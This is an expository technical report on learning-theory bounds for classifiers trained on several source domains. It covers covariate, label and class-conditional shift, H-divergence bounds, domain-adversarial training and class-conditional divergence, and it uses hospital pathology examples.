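# Bounding target error by class-conditional feature divergence when a classifier is trained on several source domains

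## Several source domains, one unseen target: the setting and the terms

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Standard learning theory assumes that the training examples and the examples the classifier is later used on come from the same probability distribution. Often they do not, and accuracy can drop sharply. Some theorems bound how large the drop can be. One family of these theorems applies when the training data come from several sources, and compares each source with the new setting one class at a time.

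Tumour detection is a good example because laboratories stain and scan thin slices of tissue, and the resulting colours vary between hospitals. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark from 50 scanned slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. They cut the slides into patches 96 pixels square, and the task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply 302,436 patches for training, and a fourth supplies 34,904 for choosing among trained models. The fifth, which they picked because its patches looked the most distinctive, supplies 85,054 for the final test. A standard neural network correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of those from the fifth. When they moved one slide from the fifth hospital into the training set, accuracy on its other nine slides rose from 71.0% to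 82.9%, so the drop came mostly from the change of hospital, not from unusually hard patches.

Newer networks have the same problem. *Foundation models* for pathology are large pretrained networks that turn tissue images into general-purpose features. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten it evaluated strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning improved cross-centre robustness for every model it tried.

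### Domains, risk and features

A *domain* is a probability distribution over pairs (X, Y), where X is an input and Y is its correct class. The *source domains*, numbered m = 1, …, M, supply the labelled training data. The *target domain* T is the one on which the classifier needs to perform well. The classes are numbered y = 1, …, L. In the hospital case, M is 3 and L is 2.

The *risk* of a classifier h on a domain is its probability of misclassifying an example drawn from that domain:

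R_T(h) = P_T(h(X) ≠ Y) on the target, and R_m(h) = P_m(h(X) ≠ Y) on source m.

The risk is the average of the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An accuracy of 70.3% therefore corresponds to an estimated risk of 0.297. The 0–1 loss gives a missed tumour and a false alarm the same weight, although a hospital would weight them differently.

The theory splits the classifier into two steps, h = g∘φ, meaning h(x) = g(φ(x)). The *feature map* φ turns an input into a representation, usually a list of numbers, and the *head* g turns the representation into a class. In a neural network, φ is typically everything before the last layer, although the analyst may split the network elsewhere. The split matters because two hospitals that use different stains have different distributions of X, but a feature map that discards colour might give them the same distribution of φ(X).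 Such agreement is easy to achieve on its own. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a φ that sends every input to the same point gives all domains the same distribution of φ(X) but is useless for prediction.

### What the learner can estimate

In *domain generalisation* the learner has several labelled sources and no data at all from the target. In *domain adaptation* it also has target inputs, but without their labels. Both situations occur in hospitals, and Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, treat them side by side: sometimes the new hospital can hand over unannotated slides in advance, and sometimes nobody knows yet which hospital it will be. Usage varies, and Wu and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably,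 but the difference decides which terms of a bound anyone can calculate. Without further assumptions, it comes to this:

| Quantity | Domain generalisation | Domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on each source | yes | yes |
| Class frequencies in each source | yes | yes |
| Source features within one class | yes | yes |
| Target features, all classes pooled | no | yes |
| Target class frequencies | no | no |
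| Target features within one class | no | no |
| Target risk | no | no |

Unlabelled target data therefore fill in only one row. Learning anything more about the target, including its class frequencies, requires an assumption about how the domains are related.

### Three ways for a distribution to change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

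According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), it is convenient to factor the joint distribution through P(Y | X) when the input causes the label, and through P(X | Y) when the label causes the input. Tumour detection is an example of the second case, because the disease changes how the tissue looks.

A toy version of the hospital problem illustrates the kinds of shift. Suppose a classifier's only input is whether a patch is dark or pale. In the source, half the patches contain tumour; 90% of tumour patches are dark, and so are 30% of normal ones. The classifier labels dark patches "tumour" and pale ones "normal". It misclassifies the pale tumour patches (5% of all patches) and the dark normal patches (15%), so its source risk is 0.20. Each table below gives shares of all patches.

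**Covariate shift** changes P(X) and leaves P(Y | X) fixed.

| | Source, dark | Source, pale | Target, dark | Target, pale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Normal | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Dark patches fall from 60% of the total to 20%, but a dark patch still contains tumour with probability 0.75 and a pale one with probability 0.125. The classifier's risk falls to 0.15, so a shift does not always increase risk.

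**Label shift** changes P(Y) and leaves P(X | Y) fixed.

| | Source, dark | Source, pale | Target, dark | Target, pale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Normal | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Tumour is rarer here, at 20% of patches, but each class looks the same as before. The risk rises to 0.26 because this classifier does worse on normal patches, which are now more common.

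**Class-conditional shift** changes P(X | Y). The table keeps P(Y) fixed to isolate the effect.

| | Source, dark | Source, pale | Target, dark | Target, pale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Normal | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The new hospital's stain turns 70% of normal patches dark instead of 30%, which doubles the risk to 0.40. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* calls this conditional shift. Conditional shift is the closest match to the hospital benchmark, because Koh and colleagues made the training and test sets each half tumour and half normal, and they cite earlier work that identifies staining as the main difference between hospitals.

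These categories overlap. In the covariate-shift table, the share of tumour patches that are dark drops from 90% to 60%, so the class-conditional distributions also change. Covariate shift and label shift can also occur together, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader class of shifts that includes any sequence of the two.

Unlabelled data may not reveal which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose a new hospital sends unlabelled patches and 42% of them are dark. Under label shift, the tumour share π must satisfy 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.42, so π is 0.20 and the classifier's risk is 0.26. Under covariate shift, the same 42% implies a tumour share of about 0.39 and a risk of about 0.18. Both explanations fit the observed patches perfectly, so someone has to choose between them using knowledge of the hospitals. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023)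 states more generally, under its own assumptions, that data alone cannot separate the two kinds of shift.

### Upper bounds, and when they are vacuous

Comparing domains requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

d_TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. When there are finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. In the class-conditional table, the distance between the source and target colour distributions is 0.40 for normal patches and 0 for tumour patches. The distance between the joint distributions of colour and class is 0.20.

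A bound on target risk follows at once. "The classifier is wrong" is itself an event, so its probability cannot differ between two domains by more than their total variation distance:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d_TV(P_S, P_T),

where S is a single source and the distance is between joint distributions. For the class-conditional table this gives 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, exactly the true risk. An *upper bound* is any inequality of this type: it puts a ceiling on a quantity nobody can observe, the target risk, in terms of other quantities that one hopes are easier to obtain.

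The joint distance can't be measured here because it involves target labels, and a learner with enough of those could measure the target risk directly. Even for inputs alone, total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from finite samples, as Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*. Two batches of scans from the same hospital will almost never share an identical image, so the total variation distance between their empirical distributions is almost always 1, even though the underlying distribution hasn't changed. Later bounds avoid this problem by counting only the events that some permitted head g could pick out.

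Every risk is at most 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out and is usually called *vacuous*. A bound just below 1 is hardly more useful. It is more useful to compare a bound with chance error, which is 1 − 1/L when guessing among L equally frequent classes, or 0.5 for two classes. If some classes are more frequent than others, always answering the most frequent one has an even lower risk. In the label-shift table, always answering "normal" has a risk of only 0.20, so a bound of 0.30 on that target would not guarantee that a classifier beats a constant answer.

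Bounds for neural networks are usually vacuous. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 published bounds for domain adaptation. They found that 22 contained a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, even under favourable assumptions, and that none of the 25 papers had calculated its whole bound. They then calculated four bounds, some of them adapted from the published ones, on a digit-recognition task and an X-ray task. They chose easy conditions: covariate shift, and *overlap*, meaning that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source. All four bounds exceeded 1, and so were vacuous, on both tasks. Some became informative only after Breitholtz and Johansson tightened the part that accounts for finite samples. They did this by using some of the training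 data to set the reference point from which the bound measures how far training moved the network.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

For any fixed classifier h, however accurate on the sources, there is a target on which its risk is 1. The target's inputs have exactly the source distribution, but each input x has a label other than h(x). Unlabelled target data would not reveal the problem, because the input distribution is unchanged. No theorem can rule out such a target without an assumption about how source and target labels are related.

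*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that neither a cleverer learner nor a mild assumption such as covariate shift is enough to guarantee low target error. In one example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line, with source points at the odd positions and target points at the even ones. Every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1. Covariate shift holds because no input has two labels, and with fine enough spacing the two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable to any rule based on intervals. Yet a threshold classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target point, except possibly the first.

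The theorems extend this to all learners. They use two possible targets with identical inputs and opposite labels, both consistent with everything the learner observes. Whatever classifier the learner returns, and however much data it has, the classifier's risks on the two targets add up to 1, so its risk on at least one of them is at least 1/2. Covariate shift does not guarantee success even when combined with either closely matching inputs or the existence of a classifier that does well on both domains.

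Training on a wider range of data also does not remove the need for an assumption. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a training distribution can cover infinitely many inputs and still miss the ones on which the candidate labelling rules disagree, in which case every learner fails on some target at least half the time. The training data therefore needs to include inputs that distinguish between rules that would label the target differently.

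The bounds in this report rely on the features of each class being distributed in the target much as they are in the sources. Wu and colleagues express this as an inequality, in which the target risk is at most the weighted source risk plus the largest class-conditional divergence, Ψ. The *weighted source risk* is the average error on the sources after multiplying each class's errors by an *importance weight*, the target frequency of that class divided by its source frequency. Ψ is the largest gap, over all sources and classes, between target and source features of the same class.

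The toy tables show the inequality at its best and worst. Under label shift, Ψ is 0, the weights are 0.4 for tumour and 1.6 for normal, and the bound is 0.4 × 0.05 + 1.6 × 0.15 = 0.26, which equals the true target risk. Under class-conditional shift, both weights are 1 and Ψ is 0.40, so the bound is 0.60 against a true risk of 0.40. This bound is worse than chance for two balanced classes because the inequality applies the shift among normal patches to the tumour patches too, although the tumour patches did not shift.

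## Earlier bounds that compare overall feature distributions

The bound with Ψ compares domains one class at a time, which requires target labels. An older family of bounds pools the classes and compares the *marginal* feature distributions, which are the distributions of φ(X) over all examples in each domain. Estimating the target marginal takes only unlabelled data. These bounds became the standard theory of domain adaptation, and several popular training methods are based on them. But pooling the classes adds a term to the bound, and estimating that term requires target labels.

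### The bound for one source

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and let H be the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. The *H-divergence* between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in how often any one classifier in H outputs 1:

d_H(P, Q) = sup_{h ∈ H} |P(h = 1) − Q(h = 1)|.

This is total variation distance restricted to the events that some classifier in H can pick out. If H contains every possible classifier, the two are equal. If H contains only the two constant classifiers, the H-divergence is always 0. (Many papers put a factor of 2 in front and halve it again in the bound. The formulas here leave out both.)

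The bound needs a second divergence, which looks at where two classifiers disagree:

d_HΔH(P, Q) = sup_{h, h′ ∈ H} |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|.

This *HΔH-divergence* can be much larger than the H-divergence. Suppose H contains the thresholds on a line, half the source examples lie at −1 and half at 1, and every target example lies at 0. A threshold between −1 and 1 has half the source and all of the target on one side, a difference of 0.5. A threshold further out has everything on one side, a difference of 0, so the H-divergence is 0.5. But thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 disagree on all of the target and none of the source, so the HΔH-divergence is 1.

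The last ingredient is the *joint error* λ, the smallest total risk that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains:

λ = min_{h ∈ H} [R_S(h) + R_T(h)].

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a first version of the bound in 2006. Their later paper, *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009), gave it the form that most people now use. For every h in H,

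R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d_HΔH(P_S, P_T) + λ.

The proof goes through h*, the classifier with the smallest joint error, in three steps:

1. If h is wrong on a target example, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).
2. The probability of disagreement changes between domains by at most the HΔH-divergence. So P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + d_HΔH(P_S, P_T).
3. If h and h* disagree on a source example, one of them is wrong. So P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

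Adding these up gives the bound, because R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) = λ.

For the toy hospitals, where a classifier sees only whether a patch is dark or pale, the terms are as follows.

| Shift | Source risk | HΔH-divergence | λ | Bound | True target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Label | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Class-conditional | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

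The class-by-class bound gave 0.26 and 0.60 for the last two rows. The pooled bound does so badly here because the classifier being tested, "dark means tumour", is also the best joint classifier. That makes λ equal to R_S(h) + R_T(h), so the right-hand side contains the target risk, and the inequality holds whatever the target risk is. The bound can be useful only when λ is small, and λ is at least the lowest target risk any classifier in H can reach.

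### Estimating the divergence

Unlike total variation, the H-divergence can be estimated from samples, as long as H isn't too complex. The estimate comes from training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. Let e be the lowest error of any classifier in H on this task, with equal numbers of examples from both domains. If H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, the H-divergence between the samples is 1 − 2e. When no classifier in H does better than guessing, e = 0.5 and the divergence is 0.

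Finding the best linear domain classifier is computationally intractable in general, so in 2006 Ben-David and colleagues trained one using a loss that is easier to minimize. If that classifier isn't optimal, the estimated divergence is too low, and they acknowledge that using this estimate in their bound doesn't give a valid upper bound on target error.

They tried it on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The source was 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and the target was biomedical abstracts. They compared three feature sets: the roughly 3 million original features, a random projection of those to 200 dimensions, and a 200-dimensional representation from *structural correspondence learning*. This method describes words by how often they occur alongside features common in both domains.

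| Features | Source training loss | Estimated divergence (maximum 1) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 0.90 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.11 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.07 | 0.11 | 21.6% |

The best features have both a low source loss and a low divergence, as the bound suggests. But divergence alone predicts error poorly. The random projection matches the domains as well as structural correspondence learning does, yet it has more than twice the error of the original features. The original features have a divergence near the maximum, but their error is within four percentage points of the best result. Nobody measured λ for any of the three feature sets.

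### Several sources

With several sources, the target may resemble a blend of them more than it resembles any one. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, compare the target with *mixtures* of the sources. A mixture has the distribution Σ_m π_m P_m, where the weights π_m are non-negative and add up to 1. One draws from it by picking source m with probability π_m and then drawing an example from that source. Their bound is

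R_T(h) ≤ Σ_m π_m R_m(h) + γ + ε + labelling gap,

with these terms:

- Σ_m π_m R_m(h) is the average source risk, using the weights of the mixture nearest to the target.
- γ is the divergence between the target and that nearest mixture.
- ε is the largest divergence between any two sources.
- The labelling gap is the average difference between the probabilities of class 1 that the target and the mixture assign to the same input. It is 0 under covariate shift.

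Wang and colleagues give a version with a joint error, for the target and the nearest mixture, in place of the labelling gap.

The result relies on a lemma: if no two sources are more than ε apart, then no two mixtures of them are either. For any event A, the difference in probability between mixtures with weights π and π′ is

Σ_k Σ_l π_k π′_l [P_k(A) − P_l(A)],

an average of differences between pairs of sources, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

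As an example, suppose patches come in three shades and the classifiers can single out any combination of shades.

| | Dark | Medium | Pale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (source) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hospital B (source) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| New hospital (target) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The sources are 0.4 apart, so ε is 0.4. Every mixture of them has 20% pale patches and the new hospital has 40%, so γ is 0.2. The two divergence terms therefore add 0.6 to the bound, even though the new hospital is only 0.3 away from each source.

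Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, reduce this slack by letting the reference point be something other than a mixture. For any fixed weights a_m that add up to 1, they show that

R_T(h) ≤ Σ_m a_m R_m(h) + min_{Q ∈ O} d_HΔH(Q, P_T) + ε + Σ_m a_m λ_m,

where λ_m is the joint error for source m and the target. The reference set O can be any set of distributions whose average divergence from the sources, with weights a_m, is at most ε. All the distributions within ε of every source form one such set, and it includes all the mixtures. The proof applies the one-source bound to each source, averages the results, and uses the triangle inequality to pass from each source to the target through the nearest member of O.

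In the example, the new hospital is within 0.4 of both sources, so it belongs to O. The second term drops from 0.2 to 0, and the divergence terms add 0.4 instead of 0.6. The gain is not always useful. In an example from the paper, one source is uniform between 0 and 2 and the other between 2 and 4. The uniform distribution between 1 and 3 belongs to O even though it is not a mixture of the two sources. But the sources don't overlap, so ε is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

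Later methods try to reduce the term ε, but the bound does not always need it. If the target is a mixture of the sources and all domains share the same labelling rule, then the target risk equals Σ_m π_m R_m(h) exactly. Albuquerque and colleagues still add ε in this case because they compare the target with each source separately in their proof. Including ε is reasonable when the learner has to fix its weights without knowing the target's. Even then, the largest source risk bounds the target risk for every possible mixture, without any ε. A learner can therefore guard against an unknown mixture by doing well on every source, whether or not the sources are similar.

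*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) also uses mixtures, but of joint distributions of inputs and labels instead of input distributions alone, to cover label shift too.

### From the bound to domain-adversarial training

The one-source bound has two terms that a learner can estimate, the source risk and the divergence. If λ is small and stays small, it makes sense to look for features that make both of the others small. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built a training method on this reasoning. It trains three networks together: the feature map φ, the head g, and a domain classifier D that tries to tell from φ(X) whether an example came from the source or the target. The objective is

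min_{φ, g} max_D [L_class(g∘φ) − α L_domain(D∘φ)],

where L_class is the classification loss on the source, L_domain is the domain classifier's loss, and α sets the balance between them. D learns to separate the domains, while φ learns features that help g and defeat D. The only unusual component is a *gradient reversal layer* between φ and D. It passes features forward unchanged, and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back.

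Ganin and colleagues note that the target risk can be low only if λ is. The objective has no term for λ, however.

Domain generalisation has no target examples to give D, so the usual substitute is a domain classifier that predicts which source an example came from. Albuquerque and colleagues train one classifier per source to separate it from the rest, because a classifier for every pair would soon become impractical. Sicilia and colleagues point out that the one-source bound gives no reason for this training, because its divergence is between source and target, while the training only brings sources closer to each other. The multi-source bounds do give a reason, since they contain ε.

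But reducing ε can increase the target's distance from O. O is the set of distributions within ε of the sources, so it shrinks as training brings the sources together, and it may leave the target outside. In the example, this happens if the feature map merges dark and medium. Hospitals A and B then both have 80% dark-or-medium patches and 20% pale ones, so ε is 0. The new hospital has 60% and 40%, so its distance from O rises from 0 to 0.2. The total still falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but if dark patches were mostly tumour and medium ones mostly normal, the merger also removes information the head needed to tell tumour from normal tissue.

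Albuquerque and colleagues tested their method on PACS, a benchmark of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Training on three styles with the method usually reduced the estimated divergence between the sources, and in most cases also reduced the divergence between the sources and the unseen fourth style. This is encouraging about γ, but the experiment covers only four image styles and does not measure the joint error.

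### How alignment can raise the joint error

The bound holds for any fixed feature map. Once training changes φ, the joint error changes with it:

λ(φ) = min_g [R_S(g∘φ) + R_T(g∘φ)].

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that fixing φ can't increase the divergence or decrease λ, compared with the bound on the raw inputs, where the learner chooses both φ and g. Fixing φ leaves fewer classifiers, so the largest disagreement among them can't grow and their smallest joint error can't shrink. Training for alignment reduces the divergence, which the learner can observe, but may increase λ, which it can't observe.

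The worst case takes only one feature and two equally frequent classes.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Feature in class 0 | N(−1, 1) | N(1, 1) |
| Feature in class 1 | N(1, 1) | N(−1, 1) |
| Feature, classes pooled | equal mix of the two | equal mix of the two |
| Risk when predicting class 1 above 0 | 0.159 | 0.841 |

N(μ, 1) is the normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The classes swap places between source and target, so the pooled distributions are identical and every divergence between them is 0. No domain classifier can do better than random guessing, and adversarial training cannot reduce the divergence further. The best possible source classifier, a threshold at 0, misclassifies 84.1% of the target.

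The bound still holds because λ is 1. At any value of the feature, the proportion of class 1 in the source equals the proportion of class 0 in the target, so whatever a head predicts there, its error probabilities on the source and the target add up to 1. The bound is therefore 0.159 + 0 + 1 = 1.159, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Matching feature distributions can fail even when the domains, unlike those in the previous example, do not contradict each other from the start. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the feature map creates the contradiction. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect on both domains,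 so λ is 0. Let φ add 1 to the source inputs and subtract 1 from the target inputs. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, but label 1 is in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. The source and target risks of any head now add up to 1. For the family of interval classifiers, the divergence has gone from 1 to 0 and λ from 0 to 1, so the bound is no better than before.

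Johansson and colleagues get a similar result just by choosing which variable to use. Their inputs are points in a square centred on the origin, and the label is 1 in the upper half. The source covers the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and the target covers the other two. Each coordinate on its own is uniform in both domains, so either one gives perfectly aligned features. Either one also gives zero source risk. A classifier based on the vertical coordinate is perfect on the target, but one based on the horizontal coordinate learns to label the left half 1 and gets every target point wrong. Source labels and unlabelled target points give no grounds for choosing between the two coordinates.

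The same square shows why the choice of divergence matters. The 2006 version of the bound used the H-divergence, and the later version uses the HΔH-divergence. If H contains thresholds on either coordinate, then the H-divergence and λ are both 0, and the classifier "left means 1" has a source risk of 0. The 2006 inequality would therefore put its target risk at 0, but that risk is 1. The HΔH-divergence is 1, because "left means 1" and "top means 1" always agree on the source and never on the target.

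Both groups offer a different bound. Zhao and colleagues replace λ with the labelling gap:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d(P_S, P_T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|},

where f_S and f_T give the probability of class 1 for each input, E_S and E_T are averages over the two domains, and d is a close relative of the HΔH-divergence. In the example with swapped normal distributions the gap is 0.683, and the bound is 0.159 + 0 + 0.683, which after rounding is the true target risk of 0.841. It is a much better bound than 1.159, but calculating the gap takes target labels as well. Nor does assuming covariate shift remove it. As Johansson and colleagues point out, two domains can share a labelling rule for X and have different ones for φ(X), because φ may merge inputs that have different labels.

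Their own bound depends on how well the source covers the target, and doesn't require the distributions to match. It has three terms. The first is the source loss, reweighted by the ratio of target to source density wherever the source has enough data. The second is a penalty for target features in regions where the source has little data. The third is the extra error on the target from information that φ discards. If the source covers the target well, the second term can be 0 even when the two distributions differ a lot. The third term is 0 if φ is invertible, but otherwise nobody can observe it.

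### When class frequencies differ

A learner may avoid swapping the classes, but if class frequencies differ between domains, aligned features guarantee some error. Suppose half the source patches contain tumour but only 20% of the target patches do, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains. Any head then predicts "tumour" at the same rate in both. That rate differs from the two true frequencies by at least 0.30 in total, so R_S + R_T is at least 0.30.

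Zhao and colleagues prove a general result that also covers partial alignment. They use the *Jensen–Shannon distance* d_JS, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the square root of an average: the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them. If the class frequencies are at least as far apart as the features, then

R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ [d_JS(class frequencies) − d_JS(features)]².

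The proof starts from the fact that predicted class frequencies can't differ between domains by more than the feature distributions do. Within each domain, the distance between predicted and true class frequencies is at most the square root of the risk. The triangle inequality combines these facts into a bound on the distance between the two domains' true class frequencies, and rearranging that bound gives the result.

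For frequencies of 50% and 20% and perfectly aligned features, the formula gives 0.037, far below the 0.30 from direct counting. It also gives 0 for Zhao and colleagues' example above, where the class frequencies are equal and the risks add up to 1. So the formula proves that the problem exists but gives little information about its size. They conclude that when the class frequencies differ, aligning features while minimising source error will only increase the target error. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which gives a lower bound on the sum of the two risks and doesn't imply that each further step of alignment increases the target error. In their digit-recognition runs, however, target accuracy did peak early and then decline as adversarial training continued.

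### Replies to the objection

The usual reply is to assume that the joint error is small. In 2006 Ben-David and colleagues argued that the troublesome cases don't arise in realistic problems if H is rich enough, because the labelling rule is usually about equally simple in both domains. This argument is plausible for a fixed representation, which is what their theorem covers. It is less convincing when training searches a huge number of feature maps φ for one that makes the domains match, since a more flexible φ can match them wrongly in more ways.

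Sicilia and colleagues discuss this problem and then assume that the joint error remains small after training, because nobody knows how much real feature maps raise it and the conditions for the lower bound are hard to check. An experiment by Johansson and colleagues offers some support. They trained domain-adversarial networks on handwritten digits, and the networks did steadily worse as they removed more digit classes from the target. But when they kept the learned features and fitted a new head using target labels, it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target data, so the features had kept most of the information about the target classes. This doesn't show that λ(φ) was small, however, because λ(φ) requires one head to work on both domains, and the new head only had to work on the target.

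Another option, suggested by Johansson and colleagues, is to stop φ from discarding information, for example by adding a loss that rewards features from which a second network can reconstruct the input. They conjecture that a nearly invertible φ loses less information. But a fully invertible φ leaves the total variation distance between domains unchanged, so reconstruction and alignment conflict.

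Other responses change what the training aligns. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on transfer from simulation to the real world, distinguishes two ways marginal alignment can fail: the classes can swap places, or differing class frequencies can force examples of one class to mix with another. Reweighting the source classes to match the target's frequencies addresses the second problem. When label shift is large, Sicilia and colleagues recommend a version of domain-adversarial training that does this. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) also considers matching features within each class. Reweighting doesn't help with the swapped normal distributions, because both classes are equally frequent in both domains and every weight is therefore 1. Comparing the domains within class 1 does reveal the swap, because 84.1% of its examples lie above 0 in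 the source and only 15.9% in the target.

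## Measuring how far features of the same class differ between domains

Comparing the domains within a class exposed the swap between the two normal distributions, which pooling the classes had hidden. A bound that compares domains class by class needs a distance that handles any number of classes. The distance should also ignore differences that cannot affect the predictions of any permitted head.

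### The G-divergence and Ψ

Let G be the set of heads the learner can choose from, and let P and Q be two distributions of features. Wu and colleagues define the *G-divergence* between them as

D_G(P, Q) = sup_{g ∈ G} max_{k = 1, …, L} |P(g(Z) = k) − Q(g(Z) = k)|,

where Z is a feature vector drawn from P or from Q. For one head g and one class k, the expression inside the bars is the difference in how often g predicts k. The G-divergence is the largest such difference over all heads and all predicted classes. With two classes it is the H-divergence again, applied to heads instead of whole classifiers.

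The *largest class-conditional divergence* is

Ψ = max_{m, y} D_G(P_T(φ(X) | Y = y), P_m(φ(X) | Y = y)).

The first distribution in D_G describes the features of target examples whose true class is y, and the second describes the features of source m examples of the same class. Three source hospitals and two classes give six comparisons, and Ψ is the largest of the six divergences. Ψ depends on the feature map φ and on G.

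The true class y and the predicted class k can differ. Suppose there are three classes, and a head labels 80% of class 1 correctly in both domains. It labels the other 20% as class 2 in the source and as class 3 in the target. The error rate is unchanged, but the G-divergence for class 1 is at least 0.20. So with more than two classes, Ψ also includes changes in which wrong class a head predicts.

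Suppose a single feature has the distribution N(1, 1) for some class in the source and N(0.5, 1) for the same class in the target, and each head predicts this class when the feature exceeds a threshold t. The fractions of source and target examples above the threshold differ most at t = 0.75, halfway between the means, where they are 59.9% and 40.1%. The G-divergence is therefore 0.197. At t = 0, the fractions are 84.1% and 69.1%, a difference of only 0.150, but the G-divergence is defined by the worst head in G, whichever head the learner picks.

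The G-divergence, like the H-divergence, is at most the total variation distance, because "the head predicts k" is an event. Adding heads to G can raise the G-divergence but never lower it.

In the example, thresholds reach the total variation distance because the source density is higher everywhere above 0.75 and lower below it. They can fall short of it when the distributions differ in spread. Between N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), which has variance 4, thresholds give a divergence of 0.161, while heads that can pick out an interval give 0.323, the full total variation distance. If G contains only the threshold at 0, the divergence is 0, since half of each distribution lies above 0. A Ψ of 0 therefore shows only that the heads in G cannot distinguish the feature distributions, which may still differ.

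Total variation often has no simple formula. Pinsker's inequality bounds it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, the average logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

d_TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P, Q) / 2).

For two normal distributions with variance 1, KL is half the squared difference of their means. Here KL is 0.125, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.25, while the true value is 0.197. Wu and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality for normal features, but they first bound the G-divergence by twice the total variation distance. This extra factor of 2 is unnecessary and would raise the bound here to 0.50.

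### Why Ψ needs target labels

Estimating the target half of each comparison takes labels, because unlabelled examples reveal only the mixture of all the classes.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, prove that matching the pooled features is sometimes enough to match the features of each class. They reweight the source classes until the pooled source features match the pooled target features. If the match is exact, each class has the same feature distribution in both domains, and the weights give the target class frequencies. The theorem requires that if each class's source and target distributions are combined using any weights, the results for different classes are linearly independent. The swapped normal distributions break this condition because class 0 in the target has the same distribution as class 1 in the source. Li,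 Gong and colleagues (2018), several of whom also wrote the first paper, describe its assumptions as untestable in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows what the labels add. It has one source, two equally frequent classes and three features, each normally distributed with variance 1 within each class. For each feature, the table lists the class means and then the results for a classifier that uses only that feature. The divergences are for threshold heads, and the target risk is for a threshold at 0, the best threshold on the source.

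| Feature | Source means | Target means | Pooled divergence | Ψ | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.159 |
| Second | −1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0.242 | 0.383 | 0.261 |
| Third | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 0.683 | 0.841 |

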